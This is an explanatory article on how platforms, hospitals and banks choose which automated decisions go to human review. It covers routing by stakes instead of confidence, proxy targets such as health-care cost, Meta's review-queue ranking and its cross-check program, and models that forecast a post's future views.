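# Predicting what is at stake before a case is routed to human review

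## Why the stakes of a case have to be predicted

In selective human review, an automated system decides most cases and people check a small share of them. Content platforms, hospitals and banks all use some form of it, because cases far outnumber the people who could check them. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Routing determines which cases reach a person, and in what order. One way to route is to send people the cases where a wrong decision would do the most harm. That harm usually lies in the future, so the system has to predict it.

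Suppose a user has just flagged a post with 40 views. The platform's software must decide now whether to remove it or leave it up, but how many people will eventually see it depends on what happens over the next few days.

A patient comes to an emergency department complaining of indigestion. Triage software must immediately rate how long the patient can safely wait, based on the complaint, age, pulse and blood pressure. Blood tests, or the patient's condition over the next few hours, will later show whether the cause is indigestion or a heart attack.

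A bank has about a second to approve or decline a $90 card payment. If the payment was fraudulent, the bank may find out weeks later, when the cardholder disputes it.

The primary classifier is the model that decides a case, for example by labeling it "violates policy" or "fraud". The stakes of a case are the harm that would follow if its decision were wrong and nobody corrected it.

### Routing by confidence

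The common way to pick cases for review is by the primary classifier's score. As Lykouris and Weng describe the practice in content moderation, the platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to people. This makes sense if all mistakes are equally harmful, because a second look most often changes the answer in borderline cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) puts the value of reviewing a case with score p at the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 0.5. Reviewing a case scored at 0.01 or 0.99 is worth a fiftieth as much, so with a limited number of reviewers, such a case never gets reviewed.

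Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 posts, all of them still up. It gives 100 posts a 40% chance of breaking the rules and the other 900 a 1% chance, so it labels those 900 harmless with 99% confidence. Reviewers have time for 100 posts, and routing by confidence sends them the 100 least certain cases, 40 of which break the rules. Nine of the other 900 also break the rules, but nobody reviews them. These nine are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs with high confidence. If one of the nine reaches two million people and every other post gets 200 views, the reviewers will have prevented at most 8,000 views of violating material and missed more than two million.

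The classifier in this example is perfectly calibrated, which means that its scores match what happens on average. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) defines this formally: a share s of the cases that receive score s are positive. Here 40% of the posts scored at 40% break the rules, and 1% of the posts scored at 1% do. Because calibration concerns averages, the nine can occur even when it is perfect.

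Sensitivity and specificity describe yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the system catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. If the platform treated all 100 doubtful posts as violations, it would catch 40 of the 49 real ones, a sensitivity of 82%, and leave alone 891 of the 951 harmless ones, a specificity of 94%. Both figures count every post equally, but when posts are weighted by eventual views, the same system catches 0.4% of the violating material.

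*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) found errors in video analysis at the 94th percentile of confidence, which monitoring based on uncertainty would miss. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that label the sentiment a text expresses toward a named person or organisation. On one dataset, the least-confident tenth of predictions had an error rate of 42.22%, against 13.18% overall. Checking low-confidence predictions is therefore a good way to find errors, but that tenth contained only about a third of them.

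Moderation models also make some of their errors with high confidence. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a confidence value instead of text, on 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky. In the better of its set-ups with that kind of output, Jev was right on 86.7% of all posts and on 94.3% of those where it reported confidence of 0.8 or more, which made up 71.9% of the total. A platform that reviewed only posts below that cut-off would therefore miss about three in ten of Jev's errors.

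A more accurate AI judge is not reliably less confident when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared AI judges that pick the better of two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on the RewardBench test set, but it made 53% of its errors there at a confidence of 0.9 or higher, and 68% on the harder JudgeBench. The shares for GPT-6 Astra were 41% and 25%. Jev had the lowest shares, 21% and 12%, although it is far cheaper and much less accurate on JudgeBench.

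Errors that a model picks up from its input are even harder to spot. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) gave Jev an out-of-date summary and found that Jev's confidence separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also gave Jev an explicit option to pass a question to a stronger model. On a set of real tasks, Jev used the option for 3 of the 40 questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

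### Routing by stakes

The proposed remedy is to choose cases for human review by how much damage a wrong decision would do. The simplest version ignores the classifier's score. For example, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a software agent that works alone but needs human approval at critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. A person reviews any payment over that amount, even if the model is 99.9% sure about it, and so has a chance to catch a confident error.

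A fuller version keeps the score and weighs it against the harm:

priority = probability that the decision is wrong × harm if it is wrong

The probability of error is the chance that the decision the system took was wrong. If the classifier gives a post a 97% chance of breaking the rules and the platform removes it, the probability of error is 3%. If the classifier gives it a 1% chance and the post stays up, the probability of error is 1%. The harm is the stakes of the case, measured in whatever unit suits the queue, such as views, dollars, or hours of delayed treatment. It also depends on which mistake the system makes, since removing a harmless post hurts different people than leaving up a dangerous one. The EU's AI Act likewise defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe (European Commission, *Article 3*).

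In the example of the 1,000 posts, the one that reaches two million people has a priority of 0.01 × 2,000,000, or 20,000. Each doubtful post has a priority of 0.4 × 200, or 80. The rule puts the confident error first in the queue, but only if somebody knows how many people the post will reach.

For payments the rule amounts to a confidence threshold that moves with the sum at risk. Let a review cost 3 dollars and let reviewers make no mistakes. If the bank approves a 90-dollar payment with 99% confidence, its expected loss is 90 cents, and review is a waste of money. At 9,000 dollars the expected loss is 90 dollars. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general condition. Review has the lower expected loss when

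q < 1 − r − c/L

where q is the probability that the automated output is correct, r the probability that an error remains after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. With r at zero, the confidence above which review stops paying is 96.7% for the 90-dollar payment and 99.97% for the 9,000-dollar one.

Under the same formula, high stakes are not always a reason for review. If reviewers get 2% of cases wrong, no loss is large enough to justify reviewing a decision that has a 99% chance of being right, because the reviewer is more likely to err than the classifier. Catching confident errors requires reviewers who are more accurate than the classifier on the cases it scores as easy.

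In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied the rule to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They counted missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is then worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" if that chance is above 33.3%. They also prove that when reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, they should take those where review is expected to reduce the total loss most. The reduction from reviewing one case doesn't depend on which others are reviewed, so ranking the cases by expected reduction and taking the highest gives the best set.

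That proof assumes correct inputs. Yu and colleagues built an elaborate estimator of error probability that ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did. In use, however, it led to greater losses, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day compared with 0.416 for plain confidence. It had to estimate risks close to 1% from 1,195 rows of training data, and it sent 44.0% of days to review, compared with 31.0% under the plain confidence rule.

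Multiplying the stakes by the probability of error also makes a case's priority depend on the classifier's confidence again. If that confidence is 99.99% when 99% would be accurate, the case gets a hundredth of the priority it should. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the language models then used to screen content tended to be overconfident. A fixed limit on stakes, like the one on large payments, avoids this problem but causes many unnecessary reviews.

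High priority also doesn't guarantee that a review will achieve anything. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies risk and impact by how readily a reviewer could repair the error, then divides by the cost of the review. The method was tested on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. It left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed as ranking by risk alone (0.600 against 0.605), but it reduced the share still uncorrected after repairs from 0.881 to 0.716. However, it left more error unreviewed when errors were weighted by severity, because some of the most serious were among the hardest to fix. Multiplying risk by impact is therefore a starting point, and it fits best where a reviewer can easily reverse the decision.

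### The harm is a forecast as well

These studies use a model to estimate the probability of error, but they mostly assume the harm. Yu and colleagues call their ratio of 100 to 3 to 1 illustrative. Park and colleagues assign each type of error an impact of 1, 2 or 3. Lykouris and Weng multiply a post's cost per period by its lifetime, which depends only on the type of post. An operating bank or platform needs a stakes estimator, meaning a model, score or rule that predicts the stakes of a case before routing.

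The estimator has to guess much more in some cases than in others. The payment requires the least guessing. Its amount is on record, so the bank knows that the direct loss is at most about 90 dollars, but not whether it could recover the money or whether a thief is testing a stolen card before buying something larger. The patient requires more. Pulse and blood pressure bear directly on urgency, but the estimator still has to predict the course of the illness. Almost everything about the post is still unknown. After forty views in the first few minutes, its final audience could be 60 or two million.

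Calibration and sensitivity apply to these forecasts too, and a calibrated estimator can still have very low sensitivity. Suppose an estimator predicts 500 views for each of 100 new posts, and 99 of them end with 50 views while one ends with 45,050. The average is 500, so the estimator is calibrated, but its sensitivity to posts that pass 10,000 views is zero because it missed the only one.

### How Meta orders its review queue

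Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes the factors that decide what its reviewers see first. The list, last updated in November 2024, has three entries:

| Factor | What Meta asks about the post |
|---|---|
| Severity | How likely it is to lead to harm, online or offline |
| Virality | How quickly people are sharing it |
| Likelihood of violating | How likely it is to break Meta's policies |

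For a post that is still up, the likelihood of violating is the probability that leaving it up is a mistake. Severity and virality together serve as a proxy for the harm, and both concern the future. Meta's question about severity is explicitly about what may happen. Its question about virality is about how fast the post is being shared now, but Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (January 2022) explains that speed matters because viral content has the potential to reach a large audience.

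Meta has combined these factors with routing by confidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two Meta managers, King and Gotimer, explained in *How We Review Content* that software may remove a post it rates as almost certain to be a violation, and that less certain cases go into a ranked queue for people. They also said reviewers would become less likely to see lower-severity reports about posts that few people were viewing or sharing. A flagged post with 40 views can easily fit that description.

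Fewer cases are also reaching human reviewers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, reports that AI was doing about half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Meta (2026) has said that people will keep a key role in the highest-risk and most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Staff can recognise those cases by their type, much as a bank can see the amount of a payment, but the type of a new post doesn't show whether it is about to spread.

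Suppose the stakes estimator forecasts 500 views for the flagged post that will reach two million. The classifier is 99% sure of its decision, so the post's priority is 0.01 × 500, or 5, compared with 80 for each of the 100 doubtful posts, and no reviewer sees it. The classifier was wrong about the rules and the estimator was wrong about the audience, but its single figure of 500 didn't show any uncertainty. People route cases by stakes to catch the errors a classifier makes with high confidence, and the central question is what happens to those errors when the forecast of harm is also confidently wrong.

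## Deciding what the estimator should predict

The flagged post was forecast to get 500 views, but two million people saw it. A stakes estimator can also fail with accurate forecasts if the quantity it predicts is a poor measure of the harm. Its designers have to choose that quantity first, and their choice can reorder the whole review queue.

### Harm that a review can still prevent

The estimator should predict only the views a post has yet to receive, because removing a post can't undo the views it has already had. Suppose two posts are equally likely to break the rules, and the violation would be equally serious. One has had 1,000,000 views and will get 20,000 more if it stays up. The other has had 5,000 and will get 300,000 more. The second should be reviewed first, because removing it now would prevent more views. Ranking by total views would put the first post ahead, with 1,020,000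 against 305,000. Past views are still useful as an input to the estimator, because they are evidence of how fast a post is spreading.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models the human review of posts and defines the goal similarly. The platform tries to minimize the views that violating posts collect before they are reviewed. Nobody knows which posts break the rules until a reviewer checks them, so the model weights each post's views by the probability that the post is violating.

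By the time Facebook removes a harmful post, much of the harm is already done. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) tracked public posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They modeled how much total engagement (likes, shares and comments) each removed post would have received if left up, and estimated that removals prevented only 24–30% of it. Most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025), so the share could differ for threats or hate speech.

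When cases wait in a queue, the speed of the harm matters as well as its size. Suppose one post will get 300,000 views at a steady 10,000 a day, and another will get 60,000 views today and none afterwards. If a reviewer can check one now and the other tomorrow, starting with the larger post allows all 60,000 views of the smaller one, while starting with the smaller post allows only 10,000 views of the larger. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Meta that ranks posts by how fast the value of removing them is changing. The system uses an adapted version of a scheduling principle called the cµ rule, which multiplies the harm from keeping a case waiting for an hour by the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in an hour.

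### How far ahead to look

A forecast of future harm needs an end date. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems* suggests a week for posts, while Lykouris and Weng use the fixed lifetime of each type of post. Northeastern University reports that posts in the Facebook data took a median of three hours to get half their engagement, and that 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. Two days would therefore cover most of the harm from posts like these. The forecast should start when a reviewer is likely to reach the post. If a reviewer is unlikely to reach it for three hours, a typical post will already have received about half its engagement, and the estimator should count only the rest.

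A horizon that is too short can distort the ranking. An earlier Cybersecurity for Democracy study of Facebook found that about 78% of non-viral posts reached 80% of their lifetime engagement within one day, whereas viral posts took two days. An estimator that predicted only one day of engagement would miss a larger share of the audience for viral posts than for ordinary ones, and so understate the reach of the cases that are most important to find.

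With a longer horizon, the designers must wait longer for outcomes to train on, and the estimator may start to predict harm that the review can't affect. The emergency patient most at risk over the next few hours may be the one with the heart attack, but over the next year it may be someone with advanced cancer, for whom being seen an hour earlier tonight makes little difference. For the card payment, a short horizon is the greater danger, because a bank that counts losses after one week will record as harmless many frauds that cardholders haven't yet noticed.

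### Which mistake the harm comes from

Because the harm depends on which mistake the system makes, Lykouris and Weng give each post two expected losses. Let c be the harm the post does per hour, with a negative value if the post does more good than harm. Then

loss per hour from leaving it up = average of max(c, 0)

loss per hour from removing it = average of max(−c, 0)

Suppose a post has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm an hour, and a 90% chance of being a useful post whose removal would deprive its readers of 5 units of value an hour. Leaving it up has an expected loss of 10 units an hour and removing it has an expected loss of 4.5, so the software removes it. A perfect reviewer could then prevent that expected loss of 4.5 an hour for as long as people would have kept reading the post. An estimator that counted only the harm from leaving posts up would put the stakes at 10 an hour,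 more than twice the right figure.

Meta ranks the two mistakes in separate systems. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe assigns a severity of zero to a post that turns out to be harmless, so saving that post from removal doesn't count in the ranking. Another program, cross-check, deals with wrongful removals. When Meta's software or a reviewer finds that a post breaks the rules, cross-check can delay the removal until someone reviews the post again.

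Some posts qualify for cross-check because of who posted them. *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that Meta's lists held about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, including politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Other posts are selected by software, the cross-check ranker, which considers how sensitive the topic and the account are, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the removal is to be a mistake, and how many people the post will probably reach. Both of Meta's systems therefore use predicted reach, since a large future audience is a reason to remove a violating post quickly but also to hesitate before removing a harmless one.

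The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined the program in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. It found evidence that the ranker was picking out real mistakes. On second review, Meta's staff and contractors reversed about 80% of the removals that the ranker sent them in early 2022, and about 70% that spring. But there were too few reviewers to check every removal the ranker flagged. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta removed it, so many harmless posts probably came down even though the ranker had flagged their removal as a likely mistake.

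For accounts on the lists, the proportion of reversals ranged from 30% to 90% depending on the period. At 30%, seven in ten of the posts that cross-check was protecting did break the rules and stayed up throughout the review. Reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. The Oversight Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. In a ranking that included the harm from leaving posts up, there would have been a strong reason to put the video first.

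The Board also objected to what the ranker measured. Topic and account sensitivity carried the most weight, and account sensitivity depended partly on how much trouble a mistaken removal would cause inside Meta. An account could receive an "extremely high severity" tag if a complaint was likely to reach the chief executive. The Board concluded that cross-check appeared to serve business concerns more directly than human rights. Meta had defended the program both as a protection for people such as journalists in conflict zones and as a way to manage relations with business partners. The Board proposed ordering such reviews by the severity of the possible violation, the chance that the removal is a mistake, and the chance that the post goes viral. It also wanted Meta to remove or hide the most severe posts until the review was over, which would limit the harm from leaving them up.

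### Predicting spending in place of need

Account sensitivity is a proxy target, an easily measured quantity that designers predict in place of the harm that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of what can go wrong. It examined software used in American health care to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and left out race.

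The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then ran a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

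The cost forecasts were good. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, for instance $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The paper attributes this to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to mistrust and unequal treatment within health care. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White one, and testing it against actual spending would not reveal the problem.

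To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients the model ranked in the top 3% were Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total cost model's. But its top group also accounted for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%.

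The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have made it 26.9%. The doctors were working from a list that the score had already shaped, much as reviewers work from a queue.

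The new target is also a proxy. Medical records list only the conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so a patient with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. The hospitals also confused total harm with preventable harm by assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most from the program. Avoidable costs better measure what a program can prevent, but they still depend on who gets care.

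### Severity and scale

For posts, the obvious proxy is the number of views, which leaves out how bad each view is. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe estimates the two separately and combines them in what Meta calls the integrity value of a post:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation. It makes sense to keep severity separate from reach because severity depends on the post's content, which a reviewer can check, while reach depends on how people respond and may change by the minute. With a single harm score, staff would find it hard to tell whether the severity or the reach estimate was wrong after a bad forecast, and they would have to retrain the model whenever Meta revised how serious it considered a violation.

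Somebody has to choose the severity numbers. Suppose a spam post will get 500,000 more views and a hateful post will get 20,000. If a view of hate speech is 10 times as bad as a view of spam, the spam comes first (500,000 to 200,000), but if it is 30 times as bad, the hateful post does (600,000 to 500,000). Research can show how often hateful posts lead to harassment or violence, but how much spam people should put up with to avoid that harm is a value judgment that data can't settle. Meta makes this judgment itself, and told the Oversight Board that it had ranked its rules by potential harm based on its own research.

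The weights also affect the evidence that a system works. In a trial in August 2021, Meta's new ranking method raised total integrity value by 13% over the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 25.2%. Integrity value includes Meta's severity numbers, so the 13% gain is an improvement by Meta's own standard. The gain could have been larger or absent with other weights.

Some harms barely depend on the size of the audience. A death threat may do most of its damage when the person it names reads it, even if nobody else does. Multiplying views by severity can rank such a threat too low. If a threat has a severity of 50 and one expected view, it scores 50, while a spam post with a severity of 1 and 100,000 expected views scores 100,000. The constant in Meta's formula, which is added to expected views, protects severe posts that aren't viral. With a constant of 10,000, the threat scores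 500,050 and the spam 110,000.

However, the formula uses the same constant for every type of violation. That works poorly if two types are equally bad per view but only one does serious harm with a single reader. A platform could instead assign each type a fixed amount of harm plus an amount for each additional view, or send every credible threat to a person without calculating anything. Either way, someone must decide how many views of spam are as bad as one threat.

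The post, the patient and the payment each have a convenient proxy that differs from the harm a review could prevent:

| Case | Convenient proxy | Quantity wanted | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Total views | Harm from leaving it up, or from removing it, that a reviewer could still prevent | Includes views that have already happened, treats spam and threats alike, and misses harm to a single target |
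| Patient | Urgency level that a nurse assigned, for example on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale | Harm that faster care would prevent | Repeats the nurse's mistakes, including undertriage (rating a case as less urgent than it turns out to be) |
| Payment | Amount of the payment | Loss that stopping a fraud would prevent, or harm from declining a genuine payment | Ignores money the bank could recover, later thefts with the same card, and what a declined payment costs the customer |

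## Forecasting how many people a post will reach

Before anyone has viewed a post, a platform can use what it knows about the author to forecast how many people the post will reach. It can then correct the forecast as views and shares come in.

### Before anyone has seen the post

When a post goes up, the software has data on who wrote it, where it appears and what it contains. The author's record is the most useful for predicting the post's reach. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often people would retweet a tweet, using only facts available before it went out. They gathered 852 million tweets with links from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in outcomes it explains. A score of 0 is no better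 than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Content features, such as the linked website and its subject, gave an R² close to zero. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's last 200 tweets raised R² to 0.42. It reached 0.48 on the 183 million tweets that had every feature. Adding more features to the user's past success made almost no difference, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

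A model like this can still be well calibrated. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, but whose predictions matched the actual averages almost perfectly.

More recently, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, counted how many popular posts a forecast at the time of posting would miss. They used 788,873 posts from ten subreddits, Reddit's topic communities. Their model used each post's title, text, subreddit and posting time, along with the subjects that had recently surged on Wikipedia. They called a post viral if its engagement was in the top tenth for its subreddit and its score was at least 100. Of 11,459 viral posts in the test set, the model found 6,079 (53.0%) and missed 5,380. To find that many, it flagged 19,044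 posts, about two-thirds of which weren't viral. With a stricter cut-off of 0.5 on the model's score, it found only 307 viral posts.

The model had no information about each post's author, so a platform could probably do better. But the researchers split the posts at random instead of by date, so the model learned from posts published in the same weeks as the test posts, which a live system can't do.

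### What the first shares add

Once people start to share a post, the speed of sharing is the best evidence of how many people it will reach. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) followed 150,572 public Facebook photos shared at least five times. After a photo's fifth share, their model predicted whether it would reach ten shares. About half did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

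| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the first shares and views | 78.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

The model was right more than 80% of the time for photos from pages (the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities) and slightly less than 70% of the time for photos from individual users. It also did better on photos that had already spread further. Predicting whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 was easier than predicting whether one with five would reach ten.

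Nearly all photos stay small, so a model that always predicted a small audience would look accurate. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked whether a photo's shares would double. But doubling is too easy a test for ordering a review queue, because a photo that goes from five shares to ten counts the same as one that goes from five to 50,000. Among the photos in the study, 11% of those from pages and 2% of those from users reached 100 shares. The researchers also found that the first few shares were less useful for distinguishing between photos that all became large, which is the distinction that matters most when a few posts account for most of the harm.

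Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, measured how soon early engagement becomes a better predictor than the author's record. They tracked 46,578 memes from 25 subreddits, trained a model on those posted up to mid-May 2025 and tested it on those from the following two weeks. Just under 5% of the training memes were viral by their definition. They scored the model by PR AUC, which is high when a model finds viral posts without raising many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.05.

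| Time since posting | PR AUC | Weight of author and community features | Weight of engagement over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.43 | about 60% | about 18% |
| 3 hours | 0.68 | about 40% | about 40% |
| 7 hours | 0.80 | about 28% | about 58% |

Models that used only the memes' content scored no more than about 0.13 after two hours. The author and community group included whether Reddit had moved the meme from its "New" to its "Hot" list. That move partly reflects early votes, so the 60% overstates how much the model relied on the author and community alone. Dogan and colleagues also adjusted engagement for the size of the subreddit, so a viral meme in a small community could reach fewer people than an ordinary one in a large community.

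### Views that lead to more views

These models mostly sort posts into viral and ordinary, but a stakes estimator needs a predicted view count. One way to get it is to model sharing as a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here the events are shares, and each share shows the post to new people, some of whom share it again.

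Facebook's version counts views. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, describe the rate at which a post collects views at time t as

λ(t) = λ(0) × e^(−βt) + the sum, over all earlier views i, of Yᵢ × e^(−β(t − Tᵢ))

The first term is the attention the post starts with, λ(0), which fades over time. The second term adds a boost for every view so far. View i raised the rate by Yᵢ at time Tᵢ, and that boost has been fading since. β sets how fast the starting attention and the boosts fade.

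Two more quantities turn the rate into a forecast. Let μ be the average number of further views that one view directly causes. It has to be below 1, or the expected audience would grow without limit. Let α = β(1 − μ), which is how fast the post as a whole dies down. It is smaller than β because new views keep replacing some of the fading attention. Then

expected views in the next h hours = (current rate ÷ α) × (1 − e^(−αh))

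Over a long enough period the last bracket approaches 1, and the forecast is simply the current rate divided by α.

Suppose the flagged post with 40 views is now getting two views a minute, or 120 an hour. If β is 0.6 per hour and μ is 0.6, then α is 0.24. The attention the post already has will bring 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 more views. Those 200 will lead to another 120, which will lead to another 72, and so on, for a total of 500 more views. Dividing 120 by α gives the same total. About 107 of the 500 should arrive in the next hour.

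If the post behaves as expected, an hour later it has about 147 views and its viewing rate has dropped to 94 an hour. The software then forecasts another 393 views.

Suppose that a popular page shares the post during that hour, and the post now has 900 views and is gaining 3,000 an hour. With the same α, the forecast is 12,500 more views. The software may also raise μ from 0.6 to 0.9 because people seem to be passing this post on more than usual. α then falls to 0.06 and the forecast rises to 50,000. At a 1% chance that the classifier is wrong, the post's priority has gone from 5 to 500, well above the 80 of each doubtful post in the earlier example, so a reviewer would now see it, though an hour late.

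The formula assumes that the expected rate always declines from its current level, so the forecast can't predict a surge that hasn't begun. With α at 0.06, it would predict two million more views only if a post was already getting 120,000 an hour. The forecast is also very sensitive to μ when μ is close to 1. Raising μ from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the forecast from 50,000 to 500,000, and a few hundred views provide little evidence for distinguishing between those two values.

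### Facebook's model for any period

Haimovich and colleagues trained two machine learning models on past posts, because fitting a separate process to every post would take too much computing on a platform of Facebook's size. One model predicts how many views a post will gain over a fixed period, such as the next 24 hours, and the other predicts α. To train the second model, they estimated α for each past post from when its views arrived. In the simplest version, α was 1 divided by the average time between posting and a view, so an average of 10 hours gave an α of 0.1 per hour.

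The two predictions together give a forecast for any period:

views in the next h hours = views in the next 24 hours × (1 − e^(−αh)) ÷ (1 − e^(−24α))

Suppose the models predict 1,000 views in the next 24 hours and an α of 0.06. The formula gives about 216 views in the next three hours and 1,310 in the next week. If a reviewer can't reach the post for three hours, the platform can subtract those 216 views and count only the remaining 1,094. A model trained only to predict a post's final audience couldn't make that adjustment.

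The models use 1,889 features, most of them counts of views, shares, comments and reactions over different periods. Haimovich and colleagues measured how much each group contributed:

| Group of features | Number of features | Importance for predicting views | Importance for predicting α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the post | 282 | 53% | 26% |
| Views of the page's other posts | 484 | 9% | 32% |
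| The page itself, such as its followers | 349 | 16% | 32% |
| Shares | 276 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Comments and reactions | 460 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Ratios between types of engagement | 5 | 7% | 5% |
| Content, such as language and media type | 23 | 1% | 2% |
| Other, such as the post's age | 10 | 10% | 2% |

The post's own views best predict the size of its audience in the near future. How long it will keep attracting people depends more on the page that published it. As in the Twitter and Reddit studies, the content adds very little to the forecast. People presumably share a post because of what it contains, but early views already reflect how they respond to the content.

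The software keeps running counts, so a forecast takes the same time for a post with ten views as for one with ten million. A rival method that rereads a post's whole history could take 4,000 times as long for posts with millions of views as for posts with a few.

The researchers tested the model on 100,000 public posts that pages published in October 2020, following each for up to two months. The median error was 56.5% of the true figure, compared with 69.8% for the rival method. The model was better at ranking posts than at predicting their exact reach, with a rank correlation of 0.821, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A queue depends on the order, so it can work reasonably well even if the forecasts are far from exact.

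The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was two million views. The posts averaged at least a million views each, which makes an error of that size less surprising. Still, it shows that forecasts with a good median error can include some enormous mistakes, and a rule that routes cases by stakes is most vulnerable to those.

### The forecast in Meta's review queue

In the queue that Avadhanula and colleagues described in 2022, Meta used this kind of model to predict the future views that go into the integrity value.

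Meta adds a constant to the predicted views to protect severe posts with small audiences, which also makes the ranking less sensitive to some forecasting errors. Suppose the constant is 10,000, and two equally severe posts have forecasts of 50 and 5,000 views. Without the constant, the second post would score 100 times as high as the first. With it, the scores are 10,050 and 15,000 times the severity, so confusing the two matters much less. The constant doesn't help when a post that will reach two million views has a forecast of 500. That post scores 10,500 times its severity, about the same as an equally severe post that nobody will see.

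Because forecasts change, Meta's system keeps unreviewed posts in a pool and chooses among them whenever a reviewer is free. A post it passes over at noon can be first in line an hour later.

The August 2021 trial, in which integrity value rose by 13%, covered about 2.1 million reviews over 12 days. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 posts ranked by the old method and 963,908 ranked by the new one. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old method would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to achieve the same result.

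But the trial compared two ways of estimating severity. The old method used a single model for all types of violation. The new one combined many specialized models and reweighted them every five minutes based on reviewers' findings. The 13% is evidence for the new severity ranking, but it doesn't show how much the reach forecast improves the queue. To measure that, Meta would have to compare queues that differ only in the forecast, for example by replacing predicted views with views from the past hour. It would also need to judge the result by the views posts actually received, because integrity value is calculated from predicted views.

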